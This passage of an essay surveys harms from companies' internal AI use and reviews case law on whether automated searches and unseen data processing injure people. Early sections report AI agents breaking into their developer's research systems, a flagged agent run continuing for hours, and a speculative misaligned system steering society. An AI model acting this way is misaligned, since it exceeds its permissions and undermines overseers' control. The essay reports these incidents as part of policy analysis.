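A company can also affect outsiders by using an internal model to analyze data it collects about them. The model searches messages, purchases or support requests for patterns, for example to estimate which customers would tolerate a higher price. The company then changes its prices, what people see, or whom it accepts as a customer. The people affected never use the model and may not know it exists.

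The technical steps are now ordinary. Examples include Musk's plan for Grok to read every post on X and Anthropic's automation index, which drew on employees' own messages. Neither example shows that anyone was harmed. Stix and colleagues mention, only as speculation, an extreme version in which a misaligned system makes thousands of tiny adjustments until information and decisions across society suit its goals.

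More everyday harms are easier to imagine and don't require a misaligned AI. A model might wrongly infer that a customer is dishonest, and the company might close the account. An accurate inference might help the company exploit a customer's loneliness or debt. Whether the analysis is itself a legal injury, even before the company acts on it, is a separate question.

### Theft and misuse by insiders

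A trained model is a set of files, and anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards. For this reason, METR argues that training a model is harder to undo than using it. If employees misuse an internal model, the company can switch it off, but the files could still be stolen, even if the company never trains another model. The company could delete them, but that would not help if a thief already had a copy.

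In January 2025, METR cited the risk of theft as a reason for stronger security but did not claim to have seen a frontier model stolen. In July 2026, a leading developer's own agents broke into its research systems, though there is no sign that they took model weights.

Anyone inside the company who can edit the system prompt could tell the model to favour their own interests, without stealing anything. Stix and colleagues mention reports that Grok 3 was once instructed to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, which an engineer at its developer, xAI, appeared to confirm. Grok was a public product, so users could notice its odd answers, but an internal model's odd answers might be seen only by the insider's colleagues.

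### Do these harms all wait for an outside event?

A sceptic can accept most of this and still doubt that internal use needs its own rules, because in each pathway something else has to happen before anyone outside the company is harmed.

| Pathway | When harm reaches outsiders | Who suffers | Does it need a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults passed to a successor | When a later model acts on the fault | Customers, or owners of systems the model reaches | Not if the model acts on outside systems by itself |
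| Capability outruns safety work | When the capability spreads before defences are ready | Potentially anyone, such as users of vulnerable software | Usually, though theft or a rival's discovery would do |
| Secret power | When its holders use it | Competitors, citizens, governments | No, but someone must act |
| Steering with data | When the company changes a price, product or decision | People in the data and others treated like them | No |
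| Theft or insider misuse | When the thief or insider uses the model | The targets | No |

Existing laws already address most of these later events. States prohibit hacking, theft and coups, and many regulate unfair prices and discriminatory decisions. If a model inherits a fault, tests before release may find it. On this view, a regulator who inspects private research would spend much effort on things that may never hurt anyone, and might delay useful work, including work on safety. The sceptic can also point out that people still direct the research, and that METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low. Anthropic describes a future in which progress stalls for lack of research judgment, chips or electricity, although it thinks this unlikely.

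The usual reply is that a rule that applies at release may come too late for the authorities to act. If a fault has passed through several models, the developer may have to discard all of them, and the people who could have found its origin may no longer understand how the models were built. A stolen model cannot be recalled. If a government first learns of a company's power when the company uses it against the government, it is too late to respond.

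Even a company that monitors its AI systems well can be slow to respond. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, yet the run continued for another two and a half hours. They also consider an incident that produces 5,000 alerts, which would take roughly two years to clear at Anthropic's usual rate of about 50 human reviews a week. Staff would surely work faster in an emergency, but outside authorities would respond later still because they would have to wait for the company to tell them.

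This reply is strongest for theft, where the damage may be impossible to undo, and for faulty successors, where the early steps have already taken place. For a coup, it depends on a long series of conjectures, though the stakes are high enough that even a small probability may justify some precautions. It is weakest for decisions based on personal data, because a court can order a company to reverse a price rise or reopen an account if the customer finds out why it happened. Any case for intervening earlier there has to rest on the idea that having a machine go through people's information can wrong them, whatever the company does next.

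## Is an automated search an injury when no person sees the result?

Judges have mostly faced this question in cases about police forces and spy agencies. In the United States, the main law is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". It binds the government, and it covers a company's search only when the company acts for the government, for example when police order the search. Whether a business injures anyone by searching its customers' records for its own purposes is a matter for other laws. The Fourth Amendment cases are still the best place to start, because judges have had to decide in them whether a machine can invade someone's privacy by itself.

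### What counts as a search

American courts use two tests to decide whether the government has conducted a search. Under the older test, it has if its agents physically intrude on a person's body, home or belongings, for instance by attaching a tracking device to a car. The second test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents had recorded a man's calls with a device on the outside of a telephone booth. Under that test, the government also conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Pointing a thermal camera at a house from the street is a search under the second test, even if the camera shows only that a wall is warm.

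A search is lawful if it is reasonable, which usually means that a judge must first issue a warrant. The judge needs probable cause to believe that the police will find evidence, and the warrant must describe what they may search. The size of a search therefore affects whether it is lawful. *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2026) distinguishes three cases. If there is no search, there is no oversight. A small search ordinarily needs a warrant. A limitless search is unconstitutional even with a warrant. If a computer checks half a billion people's records and finds 19 that match, a court must determine whether the police have searched 19 people or half a billion.

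In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily hand to someone else, a rule known as the third-party doctrine. Police could get a customer's records from a bank, or the numbers a caller had dialled from a telephone company, without this counting as a search. The doctrine became much more important once a few technology companies stored most people's letters, photographs and diaries.

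### An argument that machines do not count as an audience

Tokson (2011), in *Automation and the Fourth Amendment*, proposed a way around the third-party doctrine. Internet users pass their emails, search terms and browsing histories to service providers, so many scholars had assumed that, under the doctrine, the Fourth Amendment no longer protected this information. Tokson pointed out that generally no person at the provider sees it, because automated equipment processes it all. He argued that people whose information reaches only automated systems suffer no loss of privacy that the law should recognise. He also found, from data on internet users' behaviour and expectations, that they distinguish sharply between disclosure to people and disclosure to machines.

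Tokson used this argument to protect users, though out of context it sounds like an excuse for surveillance. The third-party doctrine depends on disclosure. If processing by a machine doesn't count as disclosure, then someone whose email has passed only through a provider's servers hasn't disclosed it to anyone, so the email is still private and the police need a warrant to read it.

However, the premise is hard to limit to that use. If a provider's computer can process an email without any loss of privacy, a police computer that scans the same email and discards it would seem to cause no loss either. Under Tokson's argument, officers can't justify reading people's correspondence on the grounds that a machine has already processed it, but the argument offers much less to someone who objects to the automated scan itself.

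### Why a scan might not be a search

The Supreme Court considered a similar question in *United States v. Karo* (1984). Drug agents had arranged for an informant to supply suspects with cans of ether, one of which contained a hidden radio beeper. The Court held that handing over the can was not a search. As long as nobody was monitoring the beeper, the agents learned nothing from it, so it created only a potential invasion of privacy. The agents did conduct a search later, when they used the beeper to learn that the can was inside a private house.

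On this reasoning, a record that a computer checks and passes over is like the silent beeper, because the government could have learned something from it but did not. Kerr (2026), a Stanford law professor, adds a comparison with drug tests and police dogs in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, which he filed to advise the Supreme Court in a case about location data. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Court held that a chemical test on a suspicious powder was not a search, because it could show only whether the powder was cocaine. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), it said much the same of a dog sniffing around a car during a lawful traffic stop. Kerr likens a record that does not match to a dog that does not bark, since nobody learns anything worth knowing from the fact that a phone was somewhere outside a particular circle on a map.

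Kerr also thinks the size of a database is a distraction. It would be odd if police powers depended on whether a company kept its records in one enormous file or thousands of small ones, since the police would not know which. He compares a digital filter to a key tried in a lock. If the key does not turn, nobody has seen what is behind the door.

A search can still affect people whose records don't match. Kerr's test depends on what a result reveals "expressly or implicitly", given the question the police asked. Suppose they search an employer's database to find out which of 20 workers came in on the day of a strike, and 19 names come back. They have also learned something about the twentieth worker. Under Kerr's test, the missing name could count, even though the computer never displayed it.

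The comparison with dogs works less well for the records that do match. The Court allowed the dog sniff because it could reveal only illegal drugs, which nobody has a right to hide, whereas a data search can easily pick out lawful behaviour. *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, opens with an algorithm that flags someone who has bought fertiliser and a large truck and has emailed an address in Lebanon. A government agent then goes through the person's bank records, purchases, browsing and contacts, and finds that the person is a farmer who was asking an uncle for advice. On the human-observation view, the agent's reading is the invasion and the algorithm's flag only led to it, but the flag determined whose records the agent read.

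### Processing and querying in American intelligence work

The human-observation view has had its clearest practical success in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows US agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies and networks, without a warrant for each target. The agencies' databases therefore also contain messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. The court reviews the agencies' procedures, including the rules for searching what they have collected.

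*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the *Texas Law Review*, describes how that court dealt with automation. In 2023 the National Security Agency (NSA) rewrote its rules to distinguish a "query", which needs a justification in advance, from "processing", which does not. Processing includes machine-initiated work to identify, label or organise the raw data, but not anything that presents information for a person to inspect or makes "affirmative use" of it without a person. The court approved the change, reasoning that privacy concerns arise when someone divulges or uses the information, not when a machine prepares it for searching. In 2024 the court approved a CIA tool that mines data as it arrives but returns results only when an analyst asks for them.

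The court considered automated processing less intrusive than human review but, according to the note, did not explain why. The note's own explanation is that information inside an automated system is inert until something makes it observable. Close legal scrutiny should therefore apply when the information leaves the system.

This test has to be looser than asking whether a person has looked. The surveillance court itself gave the example of an algorithm that puts an American on a no-fly list without any human involvement. The traveller cannot board the plane, even though nobody has read their messages. The note counts the listing as something people can observe, so the information has left the system. That result is sensible, but it changes the theory, because an injury now requires only that the private information have some effect outside the machine, whether or not anyone sees it.

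Kerr's comparison to a key, which leaves no trace on the locks it fails to open, may not fit the CIA tool. The tool's details are secret, but according to the note it probably resembles a modern search engine, in which a language model turns every document into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The engine can then find messages about a subject even if they never use the expected words. Its index would contain something derived from every message, including those no analyst will ever ask about. Kerr calls an ordinary filter "dumb", and the note reports that he excludes queries made with AI from his analysis because their workings are so opaque. The note would apply the observability test to them anyway. That is reasonable as long as no one sees what the index holds about messages that searches don't return, which outsiders can't check.

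### Courts that find the injury in the search

The opposing view had an early success in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015). The NSA had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what was said. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group whose call records were among those collected, sued. The government argued that the group had no standing because it could not show that anyone had looked at its records.

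The federal appeals court in New York disagreed for two reasons. First, if the collection was unlawful, the group was injured as soon as the government took its records and kept them in a database. Second, the government had admitted that each query made its computers go through everything in the database for a match, so it was searching the group's records electronically every time, even if no analyst ever saw them. The judges observed that nobody would doubt the group could sue if officials had gone through the same records by hand. They reasoned that using a machine might make the intrusion smaller but did not take away the group's right to object.

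*Clapper* was a limited victory, because standing only allows a plaintiff to bring a case. The judges went on to hold that Congress had never authorised the programme, so they did not decide whether it violated the Fourth Amendment. The same court went further in *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), where it treated a query about an American in Section 702 data as a separate Fourth Amendment event, which must be reasonable even if the original collection was lawful. The surveillance court rejects this, and *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* sides with the surveillance court, partly because data gathered on foreign targets reveals far less of an American's life than a seized phone would. Even if *Hasbajrami* is right, it gives little guidance on scans whose results nobody reads, because an analyst makes such a query in order to read the results.

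*United States v. Smith* (2024) does address the scan. After a robbery of a mail carrier in Mississippi, investigators used a geofence warrant, which orders a company, in this case Google, to identify the phones that were inside a given area at a given time. To answer such a request, Google "must search all Location History data", its record of where users' phones have been, according to the appeals court opinion in a similar case reproduced by FindLaw. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi concluded that this made every geofence warrant a modern general warrant, the kind of unlimited permission to search that the Fourth Amendment's drafters most wanted to prevent. The court still let prosecutors use the evidence because the investigators had relied on the warrant in good faith.

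The Mississippi ruling's second ground was that geofence warrants never name a particular user. Kerr responds with *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), in which the Supreme Court allowed police to search a student newspaper's office for photographs that might identify violent protesters, even though the police did not know whom they were looking for. That seems a good answer to the objection about names, but it does not settle whether the computer searched the hundreds of millions of people who were nowhere near the robbery.

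### What *Chatrie* decided

The question reached the Supreme Court in 2026. On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. He seemed to be talking on a mobile phone as he approached, so the police obtained a geofence warrant for a circle 150 metres in radius. Google first sent them anonymised data on 19 users who had been in the circle during the hour around the robbery. The police then chose nine, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, inside and outside the circle. Finally the police asked for the names of three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

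On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed in *Chatrie v. United States* that the police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan's opinion, which four other justices joined, holds that people reasonably expect their phones' location records to be private, even when the police obtain only two hours of data and get it from Google.

According to the opinion's careful wording, the police searched when they "acquired" the data, "gained access" to it or, in one sentence, when they "demand the information". These phrases all describe the government getting hold of Chatrie's records, and none describes Google's computers checking everybody else's.

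Chatrie's lawyers had asked the justices to go further. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* explains their argument that Google, as the government's agent, had to search all 500 million users to find the few inside the circle. The lawyers compared this to opening every safe-deposit box in a bank because one of them might contain something illegal. The Court mentioned the claim that the first step was a general warrant but left it, with every other question about the warrant, to the appeals court in Virginia. The Court therefore did not decide whether scanning every account is a search of every user, and the Mississippi ruling still stands.

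Some passages in *Chatrie* seem to support the view that an automated search is an injury even when no person sees the result. The government had conceded that following someone into a home would probably be a search, but said that this did not matter because Chatrie had not gone home. The Court replied that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds". It also worried that access to such a database gives the government a "virtual panopticon", after a prison design that lets unseen guards watch any prisoner at any time. Tokson's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (Dorf on Law, 2026) emphasises that although the police looked at only a few hours, they could have chosen any hours they liked, so the period of potential surveillance was "boundless".

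That is probably not a retreat from *Karo*, where potential invasions did not count. The police actually obtained Chatrie's data, and the Court used the wider potential for invasion to explain why even a small amount of it deserved protection. The Court noted that an officer who opens a door and sees only a rug has searched the house, but in that example a person opened the door. Whether an automated search counts when nobody receives the result is a separate question.

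Only two justices discussed the scanning directly, and each wrote only for himself. Justice Gorsuch would have treated the location records as Chatrie's property. He thought the government had searched them when it compelled Google "to rummage through" them at the first step, and again when officers examined the results. He was writing about Chatrie, whose records matched, but if rummaging is enough, the same reasoning would seem to cover users whose records did not match. Justice Alito, dissenting, stressed that the police never had access to Google's files. Google had used them to make a spreadsheet of facts about a few people, which it gave to the police.

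In *Chatrie*, the Court did reach much of the result that Tokson's older argument was meant to achieve. It refused to apply the third-party doctrine because users do not "truly" share their location with Google in the ordinary sense of wanting someone else to see or use it. But it relied on how revealing the data is and how little choice phone users have, not on the fact that Google's handling was automated. Someone could therefore take a position that Tokson's premise rules out, which is that passing information to a company's computers to get a map or a weather forecast is no disclosure to the police, but a scan on the police's orders is an intrusion. This view distinguishes the two cases by the purpose for which the machine goes through the data.

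Caution about the remaining question is understandable, because if the answer were yes, no warrant could authorise the scan. Police could not show probable cause against half a billion people. Just Security notes that the same reasoning would seemingly rule out asking a phone company which phones had connected to a mast near a murder, or asking Google who had searched for a fast-acting poison. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) also lists such keyword searches among the matters that *Chatrie* may affect but does not resolve. Geofence warrants are less of an issue than they were, because Google has kept Location History on users' own devices since July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants.

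### Europe counts small intrusions

European courts can find an intrusion earlier because that finding does not by itself decide the case. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence, a court first asks whether the state has interfered with that right, and then whether the interference was lawful and necessary. A minor interference needs only a modest justification, which the state often has.

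In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights addressed this question for the bulk interception of internet traffic by British intelligence. It divided the process into four stages: the agency intercepts and initially keeps communications, its computers apply search terms to them, analysts examine what the search selects, and the agency keeps or shares the results. The court held that Article 8 applies at every stage, but that the interference increases from one stage to the next. Intercepting a message and immediately discarding it is not an especially serious interference. Storing information about someone's private life is an interference even if the information is in code and readable only with a computer. The need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst examines a particular person's communications.

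The court therefore agreed with the human-observation view that the injury is worst when a person sees the material, but rejected the claim that there is no injury before then. It also accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk. Britain lost because its safeguards were inadequate. Among other faults, no body independent of the government authorised the interception.

Police in Bavaria used roadside cameras to read number plates and compare them with lists of wanted vehicles. If a plate was not on a list, the system deleted it at once. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court said in 2008 that such a check did not interfere with a driver's rights, provided that the deletion was immediate and left no trace. In December 2018 the court reversed that position and held that the check interferes with the right of every driver whose plate is read to control the use of their personal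 data, even if there is no match.

The court's reasoning is a direct answer to the examples of the dog and the key. The police need to check everyone's plate to find the few they want, so the check is aimed at every driver, and those who don't match aren't included by accident. The court also thought that people in a free society should be able to travel without the state registering them at random and without feeling watched. This second reason has some force even if the machine deletes its record of each car within a second, since passing drivers can't know that it will. As in Strasbourg, the court did not treat every interference as prohibited. It struck down parts of the Bavarian law but allowed number-plate checks for sufficiently serious reasons.

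### Following one query

Suppose the police order a company to say which phones were near a bank at five o'clock. The company's computer checks 500 million accounts and sends the police 19 files. An officer opens three of them, recognises a suspect and never looks at the other 16.

| Approach | Accounts that do not match | The 16 unopened files | The three files the officer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
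| Human-observation view | No injury, unless the result implies something about them | Depends on whether it is enough that someone could look | Injury |
| *ACLU v. Clapper* | Injury, at least enough to sue | Injury | Injury |
| *United States v. Smith* | The police have searched them too | Search | Search |
| *Chatrie v. United States* | Undecided | Search, since the police acquired the data | Search |
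| *Big Brother Watch* | Slight interference | Greater interference | Greatest interference |
| German ruling of 2018 | Interference, even if the computer keeps nothing | Interference | More serious interference |

The human-observation view is unclear about the unopened files, because Kerr's phrase "exposed to human observation" could mean that somebody has seen the information or only that somebody now can. If a search requires an actual reader, the police could collect any number of files and search nobody until they opened one. *Chatrie* makes that position hard to defend for location data, because the Court tied the search to acquisition and did not ask how closely an officer had read each line.

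Suppose that no officer looks at the results, and a police computer automatically adds all 19 people to a list that airports use to pick passengers for questioning. Anyone who thinks privacy is harmed only when a person reads the results would have to say that nobody's privacy has been harmed, even while a border guard questions the passengers about why they were near a bank. Under the *Texas Law Review* note's version, the information escaped when the list affected how they were treated. If the computer had found no phones near the bank and deleted its working data, the German court would still count 500 million small interferences, while Kerr would count none.

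## Can a company injure people by storing, copying or analysing their data unseen?

Constitutional limits on searches mostly bind governments. A business that runs a program over its customers' records must instead comply with privacy, wiretap and copyright laws, many of which let people sue only if they have suffered an injury. Suppose an email company uses a program to scan every message and estimate which users are depressed, then stores the estimates without anyone ever looking at them. Many users would be appalled to find out, but American scholars and courts disagree about whether the company has harmed them.

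### Theories of privacy harm

US federal law forbids intercepting other people's electronic messages. Boyden (2012), in *Can a Computer Intercept Your Email?*, argues that a computer does not intercept emails if it scans them without keeping a record of their contents, because interception requires at least the possibility that a person will learn what they say. He also argues that such scanning does not harm privacy under most theories of privacy. It may lead to other harms, but he would leave those to other laws. For example, if a lender scanned messages to turn away sick applicants, the complaint might be about discrimination.

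Boyden's argument works well for a spam filter that checks a message, delivers it and keeps nothing. Its weakest point is the condition that no record remains, because companies usually analyse data to learn something. One use Boyden mentions is finding messages that discuss the symptoms of particular diseases. A program that did this would normally have to mark, count or act on those messages. The email company could delete its copy of every message and still keep the words "probably depressed" beside a user's name. The user would probably mind the company having that label more than anything else, even though it may not be a record of what the user wrote.

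Calo's *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* divides privacy harm into two categories. Subjective harm is the distress, such as anxiety or embarrassment, of feeling observed against one's will. Objective harm is the unexpected or forced use of information about a person against that person. Calo compares the two to assault, which in law is the fear of an unwanted touch, and battery, which is the touch itself.

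Neither category requires a human observer. People who believe someone is watching them can feel uneasy even if the camera is a dummy, and a computer can use information against someone without showing it to anybody. In one of Calo's examples, a person emails a Gmail user to offer a bicycle for sale. Google's software scans the message and shows the recipient advertisements for other bicycles, using the seller's own words to compete with the seller. Calo admits this harm may be negligible. In a more serious example, the police scan a psychologist's notes by computer and automatically send a ticket to every patient who has mentioned smoking marijuana, which harms the patients even though no officer has read the notes.

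Calo's theory has trouble with data that a company keeps secret and never uses. If users don't know about the depression estimates and the company does nothing with them, they have suffered neither kind of harm. That would still be true after 20 years, and the first harm might come when an honest employee told the users. Calo accepts much of this. In his view, people who face a risk of such harm have not yet suffered it, just as someone who might get burned has not been burned. He even questions whether a hidden Peeping Tom harms someone who never finds out. But he distinguishes harming people's privacy from violating it, and he thinks that some rules rightly aim to make harm less likely. A legislature could therefore forbid secret files because of what might happen later, although the people in them would struggle to claim compensation.

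Citron and Solove (2022) give a much wider account of harm in *Privacy Harms*. They include physical, economic, reputational and psychological harms, discrimination and damage to relationships. They also include harms to autonomy, such as failing to inform people, thwarting their expectations or denying them control over their data. On this account, the email company has probably harmed its users already. Citron and Solove argue that courts overlook such harms because each one is small. One company that breaks a promise about data may only slightly annoy someone, but when hundreds of companies do so to millions of people, the total harm is large.

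They also argue that plaintiffs should not always have to prove harm. If the purpose of a lawsuit is to make companies obey the law, the plaintiff's own losses may be irrelevant. Regulators have the resources to bring only a handful of cases each year, so some statutes offer anyone who sues successfully a fixed minimum payment, which works like a bounty for enforcing the law.

The difficulty with this theory is its breadth. If lost control and disappointed expectations are harms, almost every privacy violation causes harm, and proving it becomes a formality. Calo had similarly complained that Solove's earlier list of privacy problems lacked a principle for leaving anything out. Citron and Solove can reply that the breadth matters less if courts stop requiring proof of harm in cases meant to deter companies. But the Supreme Court has largely prevented federal courts from doing that.

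### The alerts that TransUnion never sent

The defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) was a credit reporting agency that had put alerts in people's files saying they were a "potential match" for someone on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion compared only first and last names, so it flagged many innocent people. Sergio Ramirez learned about his alert when a car dealer refused to sell him a car. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million.

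The justices ruled by five votes to four that most of these people had no standing to claim damages for the false alerts. The 1,853 people about whom TransUnion had sent misleading reports to other businesses could sue, because courts have long treated spreading a damaging falsehood as an injury. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files, but both sides agreed that TransUnion had not given their information to any potential creditor during the seven months the case covered. The majority compared their files to an insulting letter that someone writes and leaves in a desk drawer.

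Ramirez's lawyers also argued that TransUnion had published the alerts internally by showing them to its own employees and to the firms that printed its letters. They raised this argument too late, and it did not persuade the majority anyway. The majority noted that even the cases they cited generally required evidence that someone had read a document, not merely processed it. This comes close to the human-observation view, but the majority was discussing defamation, which by definition requires an audience. A person can complain that a company spied on them even if it told nobody else.

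The ruling protects unseen processing less than the comparison with a letter suggests. The majority listed intrusion into people's private affairs among the injuries that can support a lawsuit. It also relied on an earlier decision about keeping information that a company had "lawfully obtained", so a company that gathered its data illegally would be in a weaker position. People who face an imminent and substantial risk of harm can still ask a court to prevent it, even if they can't claim damages. The 6,332 people had not shown that TransUnion used the stored alerts against them. A customer suffers a real loss if a company's computer closes their account because of an alert, even if no employee has read it.

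Federal standing rules do not bind state courts, and Citron and Solove point out that state courts generally don't require proof of standing. Someone whose claim fails in federal court for lack of standing may be able to bring it in a state court if a state law covers it.

### What a provider could do with a phone call

The California Invasion of Privacy Act, a wiretap law from 1967, lets victims claim at least $5,000 per violation without proving actual damages, according to the National Law Review. Under the section that plaintiffs use most often against AI companies, a party to a conversation cannot be guilty of wiretapping it. Many lawsuits therefore target a technology company that another business has hired to handle its calls. If the technology company is only a tool of that business, like a tape recorder, no outsider has listened to the call. Otherwise, it is a third party and needs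 the callers' consent.

Courts disagree about when a provider counts as a third party, as FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the Technological Capability to Violate California's Privacy Laws* explains. The "extension test" requires that the provider has used the intercepted data for its own purposes, while the "capability test" requires only that it could.

A federal judge applied the capability test in *Ambriz v. Google* in February 2025. Google sells software that transcribes customer service calls for other companies and suggests replies to their staff. Callers accused Google of eavesdropping, and Google answered that it had merely supplied the equivalent of a tape recorder. The judge let the case continue because Google was capable of using the calls for itself, for example to train its AI models, and the callers did not have to show that it had done so. The judge reasoned that the statute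 has a separate prohibition on using intercepted information, so courts shouldn't read a requirement of use into the section's other prohibitions.

The capability test fits poorly with Boyden's argument, because it treats software as a possible eavesdropper even if no Google employee ever hears the call. But the test decides only whether the provider counts as an outsider, and *Ambriz* was an early ruling on allegations, which plaintiffs must later support with evidence. In 2025, the federal appeals court for California and other western states ruled against the plaintiff in *Gutierrez v. Converse*, a case about a shoe company's website chat. According to Fisher Phillips' *Federal Appeals Court Hands Out Win in Website Chat Wiretap Case*, one reason was that she could not prove that the chat provider had read her messages or tried to, even if it could have.

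In August 2025 the same court also rejected a claim that Microsoft had illegally recorded how people used a website. In *Popa v. Microsoft*, the judges compared the recording software to a shop assistant watching customers. They found no standing because the plaintiff had not identified any embarrassing or otherwise private information that the software had collected. Aiello, in *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, argues that this ruling puts *Ambriz* in danger, since an ability to misuse data is not a concrete injury. That may be too pessimistic about the plaintiffs' chances. Aiello accepts that courts might distinguish the cases because listening to a private phone call is a familiar kind of intrusion, while it is much harder to say what is private about mouse movements on a shop's website.

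Keeping the results inside the company has helped some defendants. ZwillGen's *Old Statutes, New Targets* (2026) describes *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, an Illinois case about an AI system that handled calls for a chain of dental practices. The judge applied the federal wiretap law's exception for the ordinary course of business, reasoning that training one's own model is an internal use that does not reach the public and differs from selling targeted advertising. But in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a California judge allowed a claim against a company whose AI took orders for Domino's Pizza and allegedly used the calls to improve its own systems. *Taylor* applied California law, so the rulings do not strictly conflict, but developers could draw quite different conclusions from them about internal training.

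Even read broadly, these laws would not cover much of what a company does with its own customers' data. The email company's users might claim that it intercepted messages on their way to other people, but a shop that analyses complaints sent to it by its customers is a party to those messages. The customers would need a law about what the shop may do with information it has received.

### Nine billion number plates

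California has a law of that kind for number plates, and it led to a dispute about whether merely being in a database can injure a person. Digital Recognition Network runs cameras that photograph passing cars and record where and when each photo was taken. Its customers are mostly private investigators who find cars for repossession. Guillermo Mata sued the company in 2021, hoping to represent almost every California driver it had photographed. By the time of the ruling, the company's system held more than nine billion past images.

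California's law on number-plate readers requires companies to protect the data and publish a policy that respects privacy and civil liberties. Anyone "harmed by a violation" can sue for damages of at least $2,500. Mata argued that the company had a policy only for show and that collecting his data was itself an invasion of his privacy. However, nobody had stolen or misused the data, and only his own lawyers had looked it up, with his permission.

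On 20 July 2026 a California appeals court ruled against Mata. According to Katten's *ALPR Update*, the court held that a person cannot sue if the only harm is a "subjective belief" that collecting and storing the data has invaded their privacy. The judges accepted that a plaintiff need not put a price on the harm, but the examples in the statute, such as unauthorised access, were all actual events.

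The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the ACLU, two civil liberties groups, had supported Mata. According to O'Neal's *When “Creepy” Is Not Enough*, they argued that the collection itself is the first harm, because people who know that someone is recording their movements may avoid lawful activities, including some medical and financial choices. This is Calo's subjective harm, affecting drivers across a whole state. The argument is plausible for drivers in general, but it did not help Mata, who had no evidence that the cameras had changed his own life.

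In February 2026, another California appeals court had held in *Bartholomew v. Parking Concepts* that a car park harmed a driver by recording his number plate without publishing any policy, because this violated his right to know how the company used his data. Manatt's *Reading the Fine Print* describes this ruling and *Mata* as a split. The two can coexist, since Digital Recognition Network had published a policy, but the judges in *Mata* openly doubted the reasoning in *Bartholomew*.

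*Mata* does not really decide whether illegal collection is an injury, because the statute neither forbids private companies to photograph number plates nor requires drivers' consent. The 2018 German ruling on police number-plate checks rested on a constitutional right to control personal data, whereas Mata had to rely on a narrower statute that required harm.

The size of the potential damages probably influences these cases too. If a million drivers could each claim $2,500 for being in the database, the company could owe $2.5 billion. A court that doubts anyone has lost anything will hesitate to allow such claims.

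Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires notice and written consent before a company collects face scans or voiceprints, and the Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that people can sue for a violation without showing any further harm. Clearview AI, which had copied photographs from across the internet to build a facial recognition database, settled claims under this law for a 23% stake in the company, worth about $51.75 million. Clearview sold its services to others, but the consent rule applies to collection itself, so it would also cover a company that kept the data for internal use. A legislature can therefore protect people against unseen collection if it words the statute clearly, at least in its own state's courts.

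### Why copyright owners have an easier case

Copyright law gives owners an exclusive right to make copies. A company can infringe that right by copying a book onto a private server, even if it never shows the copy to anyone. The owner doesn't have to prove a financial loss and, if the work was registered in time, can usually opt for damages within limits set by statute.

Keeping pirated books in an internal library was expensive for Anthropic. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company for copying their books to train Claude, but did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, an exception that permits some copying without permission, because it served a new and very different purpose. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than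 seven million pirated copies to build a permanent internal library. Alsup held that this was not fair use, even though some of the books were later useful for training.

Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works. A court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). Although the settlement sets no binding precedent and prevented an appeals court from reviewing Alsup's decision, it was one of the largest payments in copyright history, and it was for files that the company had kept internally.

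The first American appeals court to consider AI training was less favourable to developers. Ross Intelligence, a legal research company, had trained a search tool on material derived from the headnotes of its rival Westlaw, in which Westlaw's editors briefly summarise legal points. The tool showed users court opinions, not the headnotes. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled for Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, holding that copyright protects the headnotes and that Ross's copying was not fair use.

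Commentators disagree about how far this ruling extends. Mills reads it as ruling out fair use for training wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, takes it as a warning to companies such as Anthropic. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls it a disservice to fair use. Ross was building a direct competitor to Westlaw, and its tool did not generate text, so a court could easily treat a general chatbot differently. The decision also does not bind judges in California, where Alsup sits.

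Copyright owners do better than Mata did because the law treats copying as taking their property, but Americans do not generally own the facts about themselves. A driver can't sell an exclusive licence to know where their car was on a given day, so a company that records its location has not obviously deprived them of a sale.

Even publishers can lose when they claim an injury other than copying. In November 2024, a federal judge in New York dismissed publishers' claim that OpenAI had removed authors' names and copyright notices from news articles before training on them. Citing *TransUnion*, the judge found no concrete injury because the publishers had not shown that OpenAI had distributed the altered articles.

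### Europe regulates the processing itself

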